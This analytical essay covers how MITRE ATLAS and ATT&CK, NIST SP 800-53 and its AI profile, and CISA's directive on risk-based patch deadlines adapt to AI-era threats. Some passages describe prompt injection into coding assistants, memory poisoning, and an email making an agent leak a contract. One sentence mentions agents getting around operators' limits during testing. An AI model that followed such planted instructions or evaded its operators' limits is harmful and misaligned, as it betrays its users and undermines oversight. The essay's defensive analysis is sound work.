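ATLAS changes faster than ATT&CK. Cunningham and Dotter announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (May 2026) that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. Working with 16 companies, including Microsoft, Siemens and several banks, MITRE had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many about AI agents, and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS also had an entry for indirect prompt injection before ATT&CK did.

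Some of the new material came from companies that sell protection against the attacks it describes. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped write the first set of agent techniques. One of those techniques covers data theft through an agent's tools, much like the entry that ATT&CK added in version 20. These companies often see new attacks first, but they also benefit when a catalogue makes those attacks look urgent, so readers need to know what evidence supports each entry.

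ATLAS deals with this by giving each technique a maturity label, which users can use to filter the matrix. The entry for disguising malicious prompts, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, is labelled "demonstrated". In its case study, marked "exercise", security researchers showed in June 2025 that a connected tool could pass hidden instructions to the coding assistant Cursor. Prompt injection in general, by contrast, has appeared in real attacks on AI systems, according to its entry in another online copy of ATLAS.

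The ATLAS catalogue includes attacks that researchers have demonstrated, so it can list some techniques before criminals use them. Chang and colleagues' complaint that it relies on documented attacks is therefore only partly right.

The labels help most with threats that are plausible but still rare. In memory poisoning, for example, an attacker plants a false fact or instruction in an AI assistant's long-term memory, and the assistant acts on it weeks later. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported in November 2026 that demonstrations still came mainly from researchers and that attackers were not using it widely. Leaving it out of a framework would give organisations no time to prepare, but listing it beside phishing without comment would suggest that the two were equally common. With a "demonstrated" label, the maintainer can include it, recommend cheap precautions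 such as limiting what an assistant may store, and reserve expensive changes for attacks that have reached real victims.

A technique labelled as used in real attacks may still be uncommon. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security non-profit OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, although there had been few known incidents. The ranking may be right, because a rare attack can do great damage and victims may not notice or report attacks. But a maturity label is the same for one incident as for a thousand, so the maintainer should add the number of known cases and the date of the latest.

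### The rapid report on OpenClaw

Some events are too urgent to wait even for a monthly release. On 9 February 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) presented MITRE's investigation of security incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

The team mapped each incident to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed the steps in order. It then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depended on. Suppose four attacks start in different ways, but three of them need the agent to run a command without asking its user. Requiring approval for commands would interrupt all three, while blocking one starting point would stop only one attack.

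A rapid report lets MITRE publish advice before it has decided how to word and number permanent entries. But the first incidents in a new system may not resemble later ones, and a chokepoint in a handful of cases can disappear once attackers find another route. A maintainer who copies advice from such a report should set a date to review it, preferably soon after the next few catalogue releases.

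### Entries with little evidence behind them

Catalogues sometimes have to cover a new kind of system before there are many public attacks to learn from. When MITRE added cloud computing to ATT&CK, it acknowledged in its October *Updates* (2019) that a lack of public incident reports had made the work difficult. User demand was overwhelming, so MITRE built the section almost entirely from the community's ideas for techniques. It said the section was unfinished and promised to add more the next year.

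That was a reasonable choice, because organisations were already moving their systems to the cloud and needed guidance. AI agents present the same problem today. An early entry may describe an attack too narrowly, because it follows the one example somebody has seen, and it may offer no advice on defence. The page for indirect prompt injection in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive methods, names no digital artifacts for the technique, so the catalogue can't yet link it to the defences that apply (MITRE's *Indirect*).

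MITRE has also retired entries too early. Version 20 restored a mobile technique for delivering malicious apps that had last appeared in version 11. Version 18 had restored a technique last seen in version 6, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for October. A maintainer should therefore keep every retired entry's text, number and reason for retirement, so that it can be restored without starting again.

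### When an identifier changes

Security teams attach ATT&CK identifiers to their detection rules, which tell monitoring software when to raise an alert. Other software then uses those identifiers to choose a response, group alerts or draw charts. A change in the catalogue can therefore break working systems.

The largest recent change came with ATT&CK version 19 on 28 April 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, it split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The old tactic had grown to more than 40 techniques with little in common. Some hide the attacker while the security tools keep working, and others switch the tools off. Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that Stealth calls for analysing behaviour that looks legitimate, while Defense Impairment means that the defences themselves are under attack.

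The split made the catalogue clearer, but it also changed some identifiers. According to Hermes Codex, MITRE merged T1562, the technique for impairing defences, into a new one, T1685, and teams with rules for the old number had to update them immediately. A rule with the old number may still raise an alert, but if the response software now looks for T1685, it won't act on that alert, and a coverage chart will show a gap where a working rule exists. Not every T1562 rule maps to T1685, because firewall tampering, once part of T1562, now has its own number, T1686.

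A change in meaning is harder to notice when the identifier stays the same. According to Cyber Security 360, Stealth now has the number that Defense Evasion used to have, TA0005. A company might record 400 alerts under TA0005 in March and 400 of the same kinds in May, when 150 of them belong to Defense Impairment instead. A chart of TA0005 alerts would then show a fall of 37.5 percent, although attackers had changed nothing.

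Published research has the same problem. Using version 18, Guru and colleagues found "defense evasion" in 84.4 percent of their accounts and T1562 in 54.9 percent. Version 19 had replaced both categories five weeks before the study appeared. The figures are still correct for version 18, but anyone comparing them with newer data has to convert them to the new categories first.

MITRE made the change easier for users in several ways. D3 Security points out that most techniques kept their numbers and that MITRE supplied a machine-readable conversion table. MITRE also explained its reasons in March, though this left users at most two months to prepare. It gave them more time in an earlier restructuring. In March 2020, it introduced sub-techniques in a trial version and kept the old catalogue as the official one for about three months (*Updates*, 2020).

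Maintainers of smaller frameworks can copy these measures with little effort. They should store the catalogue's version beside every identifier, keep the old identifier in a second field after a change, and never give a retired number a new meaning. Before switching over, they should trigger a few rules on purpose and check that each produces the right response. Stable numbering also matters in control catalogues, where a changed number can disrupt an audit.

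### Why the number of techniques is a poor measure of danger

AI has weakened the link between how many techniques an attacker uses and how dangerous the attacker is, a link security teams have often relied on. IT-Online reports that the least skilled attackers in Anthropic's data used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and Anthropic's risk score was only 0.27, so the number accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the score. The score is debatable, but the small difference in technique counts between skilled and unskilled attackers doesn't depend on it.

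The number of techniques also depends on how MITRE divides up its catalogue. In July 2020, a reorganisation reduced the Enterprise techniques from 266 to 156 and added 272 sub-techniques (MITRE's *Updates*, 2020). So the rise from 216 techniques in version 18 to 227 in version 20 doesn't show that attacks became 5 percent more varied.

Defenders make a similar mistake when they count the techniques they can detect. They often present the count as a heatmap, a copy of the matrix in which a technique's cell is coloured if at least one rule covers it. If attackers can carry out a technique in ten ways, the cell looks the same whether the rule catches one of them or all ten. In a study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, Sundar's research centre found that high technique coverage can hide such gaps. The centre now recommends also measuring how many variants of a technique the rules cover and how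 good those rules are. For an attack by AI agents, a team should also measure how long it takes to respond after the first alert, since a correct alert is of little use if the agents finish before anyone acts on it.

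## Revising security controls in small releases

A new control makes more work for an organisation than a twice-yearly update to MITRE's ATT&CK, which a busy security team can put off reading. NIST used to change its main control catalogue, SP 800-53, by reissuing the whole document every few years, most recently as Revision 5 in 2020.

NIST has since turned the catalogue into an online dataset, so it can change one control without revising the rest. NIST's *SP 800-53 Comment Site FAQ* describes the process for making changes. Anyone can propose a new control or an edit to an existing one at any time. If NIST decides to pursue the proposal, it becomes a "candidate", a draft open for public comment for a fixed period. Accepted candidates then stay in a public "sandbox" until the next release.

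The FAQ also has rules for numbering, but NIST's practice no longer matches them. Minor releases may only correct or clarify the text, at most twice a year. A major release is a new revision, due every two years or sooner if there is a critical problem. Release 5.2.0, from August 2025, fits neither description, because it added new controls but left the catalogue at Revision 5. NIST has also not kept to the two-year schedule. In July 2026, almost six years after Revision 5, the newest release on its comment page was still 5.2.0. Making substantive changes in small releases is probably better than following the rules, but nobody can use those rules to predict the next release.

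### Release 5.2.0 step by step

The release followed a US executive order on cybersecurity and dealt with software updates. A quick fix gives attackers less time, but a hurried one is more likely to break something. NIST wanted controls that would help developers and their customers manage both risks. Its web page *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, which dates from 2016, has a log of what happened next.

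1. On 22 July 2025, NIST published drafts of the new and changed controls only. In NIST's *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment* (2025), it promised the final version by 2 September.
2. Comments closed on 5 August, after two weeks. Participants could read one another's comments, without names, once NIST had reviewed them. By the next day, NIST had taken the drafts down.
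3. On 22 August, NIST put up a preview of the changes.
4. On 27 August, it published the final release, 36 days after the drafts.

Users can view the release in a browser or download it as a spreadsheet, JSON (a common data format) or OSCAL (a format designed for security controls). Compliance software can read JSON and OSCAL directly, so nobody has to copy controls from a PDF.

NIST counts three new controls. Logging Syntax, SA-15(13), defines a format for recording security events so that investigators can reconstruct an incident faster. Root Cause Analysis, SI-02(07), requires a review of why an update failed and a plan to deal with the cause. Design for Cyber Resiliency, SA-24, is about building systems that keep their critical functions running during an attack. The letters stand for a family of controls, and a number in brackets marks an enhancement to an existing control, so strictly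 speaking only SA-24 is a new control.

NIST also revised one existing enhancement, SI-07(12), rewrote the explanatory discussion of six entries, and updated cross-references in many more, including the first control in each of the catalogue's 20 families. Comparing the old and new files would flag 38 entries, but only the three additions and SI-07(12) change requirements. A team that uses the files should therefore have its software separate these changes from edits to discussion or cross-references, so that no one spends a day reviewing the 34 entries that need no action.

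### Who has to adopt the new controls

Nobody has to adopt a control just because it is in the catalogue. US federal agencies start from a baseline, the set of controls expected for a class of systems, and adjust it to their own needs. The baselines are in a companion document, SP 800-53B. NIST did not change its content but gave it a new release "for consistency", so that the catalogue, the baselines and the auditors' assessment procedures all have the same release number.

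An agency whose duties come only from a baseline can therefore ignore SA-24. It would have to adopt the control if its own risk assessment called for it, if a customer or regulator required it, or if NIST later added it to the agency's baseline. Organisations that had already chosen SI-07(12), however, need to compare what they do with the new wording.

This separation helps explain how NIST could act within 36 days, since publishing an optional control doesn't immediately put anyone out of compliance. But it also means that a fast release may have no effect on security for years. A framework's owner should record both the date each new control became available and the date users were first expected to have it.

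### The Cyber AI Profile and the AI overlays

NIST's guidance for AI has moved much more slowly, through two main projects. The Cyber AI Profile applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary list of outcomes such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. It covers securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The AI overlays will be more detailed, each selecting and adjusting SP 800-53 controls for one of five cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development.

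Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, recount the Profile's early history, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* has the dates for the overlays. (Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "AI".)

| Date | Cyber AI Profile | AI overlays |
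|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Concept paper | |
| April 2025 | First workshop | |
| August 2025 | First of three working sessions | Concept paper |
| December 2025 | Preliminary draft | |
| January 2026 | Second workshop; comments close | Annotated outline for predictive AI |
| April–May 2026 | Three more working sessions | |
| Mid-November 2026 | "Reviewing Comments" | |
| Start of December 2026 | | No public draft of any overlay |

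Both projects have missed their targets. THE Journal's *Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems* (2025) reported that NIST planned to publish a draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. In Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), Victoria Pillitteri, who leads the NIST group responsible for SP 800-53, said she expected the next draft of the Profile and the overlay for predictive AI that summer, and the overlay for agents by early autumn. None of the three had appeared when NIST last updated its pages, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed only the preliminary draft of the Profile.

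NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) lists several steps between the preliminary draft and the final version: an initial public draft, a third workshop, and possibly more working sessions and a second public draft. In May, NIST aimed to finish the guidance by 2027, which now looks unlikely unless it skips some of these steps.

The 21 months since the concept paper aren't directly comparable with the 36 days for Release 5.2.0. That release made a few changes to an existing catalogue, whereas NIST had to decide what should go in the Profile's tables, which fill about 70 pages. NIST also received more than 1,400 comments, in writing and at the January workshop. At 15 minutes each, one person could read them in about nine weeks, so reading alone doesn't explain the delay. Settling disagreements takes longer, but NIST has not published a breakdown of where the time went. *Workshop Summary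 Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) itself took 16 months to appear after the workshop.

Attackers' tools kept improving in the meantime. If the trend AISI reported in February continued, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete grew more than fivefold between the preliminary draft and early December 2026.

### Stable outcomes above, replaceable detail below

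The delay harms the Profile less than it would harm a list of current threats, because NIST tries to keep lasting goals and changeable details in separate documents. The table applies this separation to an AI agent that reads a company's email. I made up the overlay's wording because NIST has no draft for agents yet.

| Layer | What it might contain | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| CSF outcome | Only authorised people and software have access | Very little |
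| SP 800-53 control | Each account has the fewest permissions it needs | A new kind of safeguard |
| Overlay | The agent may read mail but needs approval to send it | A new way of using AI |
| Attack taxonomy | A description of hidden instructions in emails | New research or new attacks |

NIST publishes the taxonomy in dated editions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) is a draft of the 2026 edition, released on 9 November with comments due by 18 December. If researchers discover another way to hide instructions in an email, NIST can describe it in the next edition without changing the control on permissions.

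NIST also wants to remove some details from the Profile that would age quickly. The preliminary draft gave every outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each of the three areas. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the first spring working session lists dropping these priorities as the preferred option, because they differ between industries, may conflict with those in other CSF profiles, and "could date the Profile". Stability over time also came up at the January workshop, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026).

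A hospital with one security specialist can't work on everything at once, so dropping the priorities would make it harder to know where to start. NIST could instead publish priorities in a separate dated file for each industry and replace each file every year. That would fit NIST's own design better than leaving the priorities out.

The design depends on the lower layers changing faster than the upper ones, but for AI they aren't. Someone securing an agent in December 2026 can use the CSF's outcomes and the controls in SP 800-53, but has to work out alone which controls matter for agents and how to adapt them, because the overlays meant to provide that guidance are the least finished part.

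### When the stable part needs revising too

The top layer can also go out of date. NIST published the second revision of SP 800-61, its guide to handling security incidents, in August 2012. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced it in April 2025, a year after the draft and nearly 13 years after the second revision. NIST moved the guide's links to a website so that it could update them without issuing a new version.

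That solved the problem of old links, but AI raises questions about the process itself. In November 2026, 19 months after the third revision, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update to SP 800-61 among NIST's plans. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cyber incidents involving AI systems and perhaps a Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST's report on the workshop warns that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants said automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A guide about intrusions also wasn't written to handle an AI system that is technically secure but does harm by making an unsafe decision.

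NIST has set no deadline for the revision, but it has already issued ten voluntary practices with two other US agencies, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. They are for frontier AI developers whose agents get around an operator's limits during training or testing. One is to confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. The practices draw on the 2025 guide and add to it before its next revision, much as Release 5.2.0 added to the control catalogue. Companies that only use agents in their business still have to wait for guidance written for them.

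### The case for keeping the basics

There is a good case that established security practice needs little change, because the NCSC said in November 2026 that such practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. According to Martin, the agency's concern is that AI leaves less margin for error for organisations that fail to do the basics.

ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites figures from the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. In 88 percent of incidents at large organisations, the attacker began by exploiting an application open to the internet, sending a phishing message, misusing a valid account, or exploiting a remote-access service. Security catalogues have covered all four methods for years. A longer list of controls may only distract organisations that haven't carried out the ones they already have.

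A separate rulebook for AI would also mean more audits and a second vocabulary. Participants in NIST's consultations felt strongly that the Profile should build on existing practice, and Pillitteri told a conference audience in May that the new guidance is "not a rip and replace". NIST's discussion essay gives the example of encrypting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which is no different from encrypting any other stored data.

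These figures show how attackers get into organisations, but most of the systems they got into were presumably ordinary. The figures are therefore weak evidence about attacks on AI agents, which many organisations have only recently begun to use. The 88 percent figure also can't show whether the relevant controls were missing, badly run or too slow. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published a week after the agency's November statement, says that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That change is compatible with keeping the same controls, but it makes delays in implementing them riskier.

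### The case for new controls

The case for new controls is strongest for AI systems that an organisation runs itself. Suppose an agent has permission to read email and send files, and an attacker's message causes it to send out a confidential contract. The access control, log and malware scanner all worked correctly but didn't prevent the leak, because the agent used a valid account to take a permitted action and no malware was involved. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage, but the organisation would still need a rule about what an agent may do after reading material from a stranger.

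Some commenters on the Profile made similar points, arguing that language models have weaknesses that standard controls do not cover, such as prompt attacks and the theft of model weights. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for agents' privileges, monitoring data and recovery tests. Security professionals quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that the preliminary draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. NIST made agents a topic of its second spring session.

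Familiar controls such as logging can raise new questions when applied to AI agents. Investigators want a record of an agent's prompts, outputs and tool use, but that record may contain medical details or trade secrets. A general instruction to keep logs doesn't specify how much to store or who may read them.

Another proposal is an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into an AI system. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the third spring session suggests fields such as the model's version, its training data, its standing instructions and the outside services it uses. Some commenters thought the list was necessary for audits, while others wanted NIST to leave it out because the standards and tools are immature. NIST prefers to put a short set of minimum fields in an appendix, which would be fairly easy to replace.

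I think a framework's owner can choose control by control, rather than once for the whole catalogue, by asking what would happen if somebody applied the existing text to an AI system. Encryption controls can stay as they are. Logging needs an overlay that lists which of an agent's actions to record. If no existing control deals with a threat, the owner has to add one in a release like 5.2.0, because an overlay only selects and adjusts what the catalogue already has.

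The Profile needs careful wording where NIST finds nothing specific to AI. The preliminary draft says "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which many commenters found ambiguous. NIST would rather write "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is better because it reports the result of a search, which a maintainer can date. But NIST's preferred definition of the phrase adds that existing activities are sufficient for AI systems, which failing to find a problem doesn't establish. Another definition NIST considered seems safer because it omits that claim and reminds organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components too.

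### Comment periods that are too short

Two weeks is a short time for a small organisation to comment on drafts, especially in late July. Its only security specialist may be on holiday or dealing with an incident, while a large supplier can assign a compliance team to the work. NIST doesn't post commenters' names, so outsiders can't tell whether any small organisations commented on Release 5.2.0.

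NIST reduces the problem a little by accepting proposals all year and emailing subscribers when a comment period opens. The August preview helped less because it came only five days before the final release, with a weekend in between. NIST also took down the drafts and later the preview, which makes it hard to check what changed in response to comments. Keeping them online with a clear "superseded" label would take almost no effort.

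A longer comment period isn't always better. The Profile had a 45-day comment period and a community of 6,500 people, according to NIST, and it is still unfinished. The length should depend on who will have to act. Two weeks is tolerable for an optional control that NIST can correct in the next release. Six weeks, announced well in advance, would be fairer for a control that enters a baseline and so creates work for thousands of organisations.

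### Versions that drift apart

Small releases produce more versions, and their identifiers are not always consistent. NIST's announcement of Release 5.2.0 lists Logging Syntax as SA-15, but the comment site lists it as SA-15(13). Anyone who looks up SA-15 will find an older, broader control on development processes. The preliminary draft of the Profile has a smaller inconsistency in its own identifier, which ends in "iprd" on the cover and "irpd" at the top of later pages.

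It can also be unclear which copy of the controls is authoritative. NIST's FAQ says that the published documents take precedence if they differ from the downloadable data. That rule made sense when the data only copied the documents, but NIST issued Release 5.2.0 as an online dataset. Read literally, the rule leaves SA-24's status uncertain. The FAQ was last updated in July 2026 but still gives "by winter 2021" as the expected date for some files.

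The change from "AI" to "SI" has added to the confusion. NIST renamed the overlays project from COSAiS to COSIS but did not change earlier documents, and the taxonomy formerly numbered NIST AI 100-2 is now SP 2400-102. Searching for only the old or new name can therefore miss relevant material. The overlays page still refers to the taxonomy's 2025 edition, which is reasonable while the new one is a draft, but someone will need to check the reference when the final version comes out.

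Commenters on the Profile asked for a machine-readable format with version numbers. NIST proposes to publish an Excel workbook alongside the PDF when the Profile is final. This would help, but the two files could become inconsistent. The safest method is to generate both from one master dataset and print the same release number on each. Matching numbers were useful when NIST reissued its unchanged baselines, because readers could see at once which catalogue the baselines belonged to.

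### Catalogues that only grow

Release 5.2.0 added three entries and, according to NIST's list of changes, withdrew none. One release doesn't show that the catalogue will always grow, and NIST has withdrawn or merged controls in full revisions. But if those revisions come six years apart and the releases between them only add entries, users will have more to read after each one. Even optional controls add work, because a careful organisation has to decide whether it needs each one and may have to explain its decision to an auditor.

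Proposing a new control is easier than proposing to withdraw an old one, because a new control addresses a visible problem, while anyone who removes an old one may be blamed if the threat returns. An owner can reduce this imbalance by giving every AI-specific control a review date, when someone must justify keeping it. If nobody can, the owner withdraws the control but keeps a record of it, as with a retired attack technique.

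Some old security advice is now harmful. Many organisations taught staff to recognise phishing emails by their spelling mistakes, but AI can now write fluent emails for anyone. Staff who still rely on that advice may trust a phishing email because it is well written. A framework that adds a control for AI-written phishing should withdraw the spelling advice in the same release.

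## Setting patch deadlines that change with the risk

Some parts of a framework can stay current without a new release if they depend on information that someone else keeps up to date. For example, the rule "within three days, fix any flaw that attackers are already using" can keep the same wording for years while the list of flaws it covers changes every week.

The newest patching rule from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines that change with the risk. *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June, tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to fix flaws in their systems. The law requires these agencies to comply, although national security systems and some military and intelligence systems are exempt. CISA made the change partly because attackers' use of AI may leave less time between the release of a patch and the first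 attacks.

### The two directives it replaced

According to ExecutiveGov, Directive 26-04 revoked BOD 19-02, which covered systems reachable from the internet, and BOD 22-01, which set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021. The catalogue lists software flaws that attackers have used. It was created because there were too many serious new flaws for most organisations to research and fix. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts 18,358 new flaws in 2020, of which 10,342, or about 28 a day, were rated "critical" or "high" severity.

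The catalogue was already a changing input, but CISA could still set unusual deadlines for individual flaws, which agencies found hard to predict. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, became public on 3 December 2025. CISA listed it two days later with a deadline of 26 December, then brought the deadline forward to 12 December as attacks spread, according to The Hacker News' *React2Shell Exploitation Escalates into Large-Scale Global Attacks, Forcing Emergency Mitigation* (2025). Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote in a post quoted by Federal News Network that such deadlines had always been "a little mysterious".

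The old rule was also weakly enforced. Agencies had to report their progress on KEV flaws but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

### Four questions and sixteen answers

Under the new directive, the deadline for each flaw on each system depends on four questions.

1. Can strangers reach the system over a public network such as the internet?
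2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
3. Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
4. Would an attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The agency has to answer the first question itself because the answer depends on where it has put the system. CISA publishes answers to the other three. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has turned the directive's deadlines into a decision tree. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives all 16 combinations, which fit into a small grid:

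| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

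News reports described the three-day limit differently. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* gave the example of a flaw that meets all four conditions, while Federal News Network wrote that three are enough. Under the grid, any three are enough, so CyberScoop's example is correct, but a reader could easily mistake it for the whole rule.

KEV status has the strongest effect on the deadline. A listed flaw gets at most 14 days, while an unlisted flaw on an internal system gets at least 60, even if an attacker could automate the whole attack and take full control. The questions do not include the severity score that usually accompanies a flaw.

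"Triage" here means a forensic check for signs that an attacker has already broken in, which is necessary because a patch generally doesn't remove an intruder. The directive requires triage for listed flaws that give an attacker total control, if the system is exposed or attackers can automate the exploit. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's recommended schedule. The agency identifies the affected systems within two hours of the listing. By the end of the first day, it saves the evidence in memory, which disappears when a machine loses power, and then installs the patch. Patching first may destroy evidence the agency needs for its investigation. The report on what happened is due during the third day.

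### What can change without a new directive

The answers to the four questions can change on any day, but the deadlines change more slowly, since CISA has committed to reassessing them each fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov. Replacing the questions would presumably take another directive. CISA also plans to update the accompanying guidance on a rolling basis, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CERT/CC labels its decision table version 1.0.0, so if CISA shortens a deadline next year, an auditor should be able to tell which deadlines applied to an older flaw.

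A change can also give an agency more time. Suppose a flaw is not in the KEV catalogue, but attackers can automate its exploitation and gain total control. The deadline is three days if the flaw is on a public web server, and 60 days if the agency disconnects that server from the internet. Once the flaw is in the catalogue, the agency has three days even if it disconnects the server, and it must also carry out the triage. That seems right, because an attacker may have got in before the server went offline.

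Because the deadline depends partly on whether attackers can automate the exploit, the rule can respond to progress in AI. An exposed system with an unlisted flaw that gives total control has a 14-day deadline if attackers can't automate the exploit, and a three-day deadline if they can. As AI models get better at hacking, attackers should be able to automate more exploits, and the deadlines will shorten without any edit to the directive.

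This only works if somebody revises the old answers. "Not automatable" is a claim about what attackers can do, so an answer from 2024 may be wrong now even though the flaw and the affected software haven't changed. The answers to recheck first are those where a yes would shorten the deadline most.

### The start on 7 December

CISA introduced the directive in stages. Agencies had to update their policies and follow the KEV catalogue immediately, and to revise their patching processes within 60 days. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the full set of deadlines and to tag every system that outsiders can reach.

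Many companies that sell cloud services to the government face the same deadline, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services, made its matching vulnerability rules mandatory by 7 December. The directive doesn't cover other contractors directly, but agencies have to review their contracts to see what needs changing.

CISA did not wait until December to apply the directive to KEV entries. Two cases from October show how it works in practice.

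### The PHP flaws

An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. Its developers had known about two serious bugs for two years but had not fixed them, because they saw no practical way for an attacker to exploit them. Earlier in 2026, specialists at the security firm Calif used an AI model to find a practical way, according to UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The developers' original judgement may have been reasonable for the tools of 2024, but it had gone out of date.

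The flaws' identifiers leaked on 20 October 2026, and the developers released fixes the next day. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* reports that CISA had seen no exploitation at that point. The flaws were therefore not yet in the KEV catalogue. A public web server running PHP was exposed, and an attacker who could run code on it would gain total control, so the deadline depended on whether attackers could automate the exploit. If the full set of deadlines had already been in force and had been counted from the release of the fixes, the deadline would have been 24 October if attackers could automate the exploit and 4 November if they could not.

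The security company CrowdStrike, cited in MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, explained that attackers had to adapt their code to the target's PHP version, application and supporting software, so a universal exploit was unlikely. But attackers could write reliable exploits for particular set-ups, including some that thousands of organisations share.

On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to the catalogue and required fixes by 29 October, with forensic triage. Under the grid, exposed servers then had a three-day deadline and needed triage whether or not attackers could automate the exploit. Internal servers would have 14 days if attackers could not automate it.

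The evidence of attacks was mixed. In ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, describes thousands of attempts in the hours before the public announcement and millions soon afterwards. By 23 October, CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attempts. Adel Karimi of Perplexity provided the clearest evidence of a successful attack, documenting one on a decoy server. According to Teknófilo's *PHP2Shell ya se explota en ataques*, the server's configuration favoured the attacker, so the result doesn't show how reliable the attack would be elsewhere. CISA did not publish full details of the attacks behind its decision.

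### The Node.js flaw

Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, includes a Google library called Brotli that compresses and decompresses data. A flaw in Brotli lets an attacker corrupt a program's memory by sending malformed compressed data. Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026) reports that a fix had been in Brotli's public source code since 27 February, without a release or a warning to users. For eight months, anyone who read the code closely could have worked out what the fix repaired. No patch deadline could apply during that time because there was no public advisory to count from.

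Node.js disclosed the flaw and released a fix on 21 October, the same day as the PHP fixes. On 26 October, the threat intelligence firm ELLIO reported an attempt to exploit it. CISA added it to the catalogue the next day and gave agencies until 10 November. When Rojas (2026) wrote *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*, CISA had not described its evidence and nobody had named a victim.

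| | PHP flaws | Node.js flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Disclosure and fix | 21 October | 21 October |
| First reported attempts | Hours before the announcement | 26 October |
| Added to the KEV catalogue | 26 October | 27 October |
| Deadline | 29 October, with triage | 10 November |
| Days from listing to deadline | 3 | 14 |
| Days from fix to deadline | 8 | 20 |

A rule based on severity scores would have treated these flaws alike. Under Directive 26-04, a listed flaw on an exposed system gets a 14-day deadline only if attackers can't automate the exploit and would gain only partial control. CISA therefore seems to have decided that the Node.js flaw meets both conditions, unless it based the deadline on internal systems.

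CERT/CC's definition of "partial control" also covers exploits that offer only a low chance of total control, so it may apply even to a flaw that can let an attacker run code. This flaw may have fitted that description in October. Red Hat had seen public exploit code cause crashes but not reliably take over a system, according to iTnews' *Fixes for Google Brotli flaw arrive for Microsoft .NET, PHP and Linux*. The security company Imperva took one over after multiple attempts. ELLIO, however, confirmed that the public exploit gave it control of vulnerable versions. If CISA concluded that attackers could get total control, the grid would set a three-day deadline for exposed systems and require triage.

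The Node.js case also shows a weakness in the first question. Akamai's *Inside Node2Shell* found affected versions on 61 percent of the networks the company monitors, but an application is in danger only if it decompresses Brotli data from an untrusted source. A basic Node.js web server doesn't do this by itself, yet it counts as exposed because strangers can reach it. The opposite mistake, counting a vulnerable program as "not exposed," is more dangerous. Outsiders can't connect to a program on an internal network, but that program may fetch a web page from a malicious server and automatically decompress the attacker's data.

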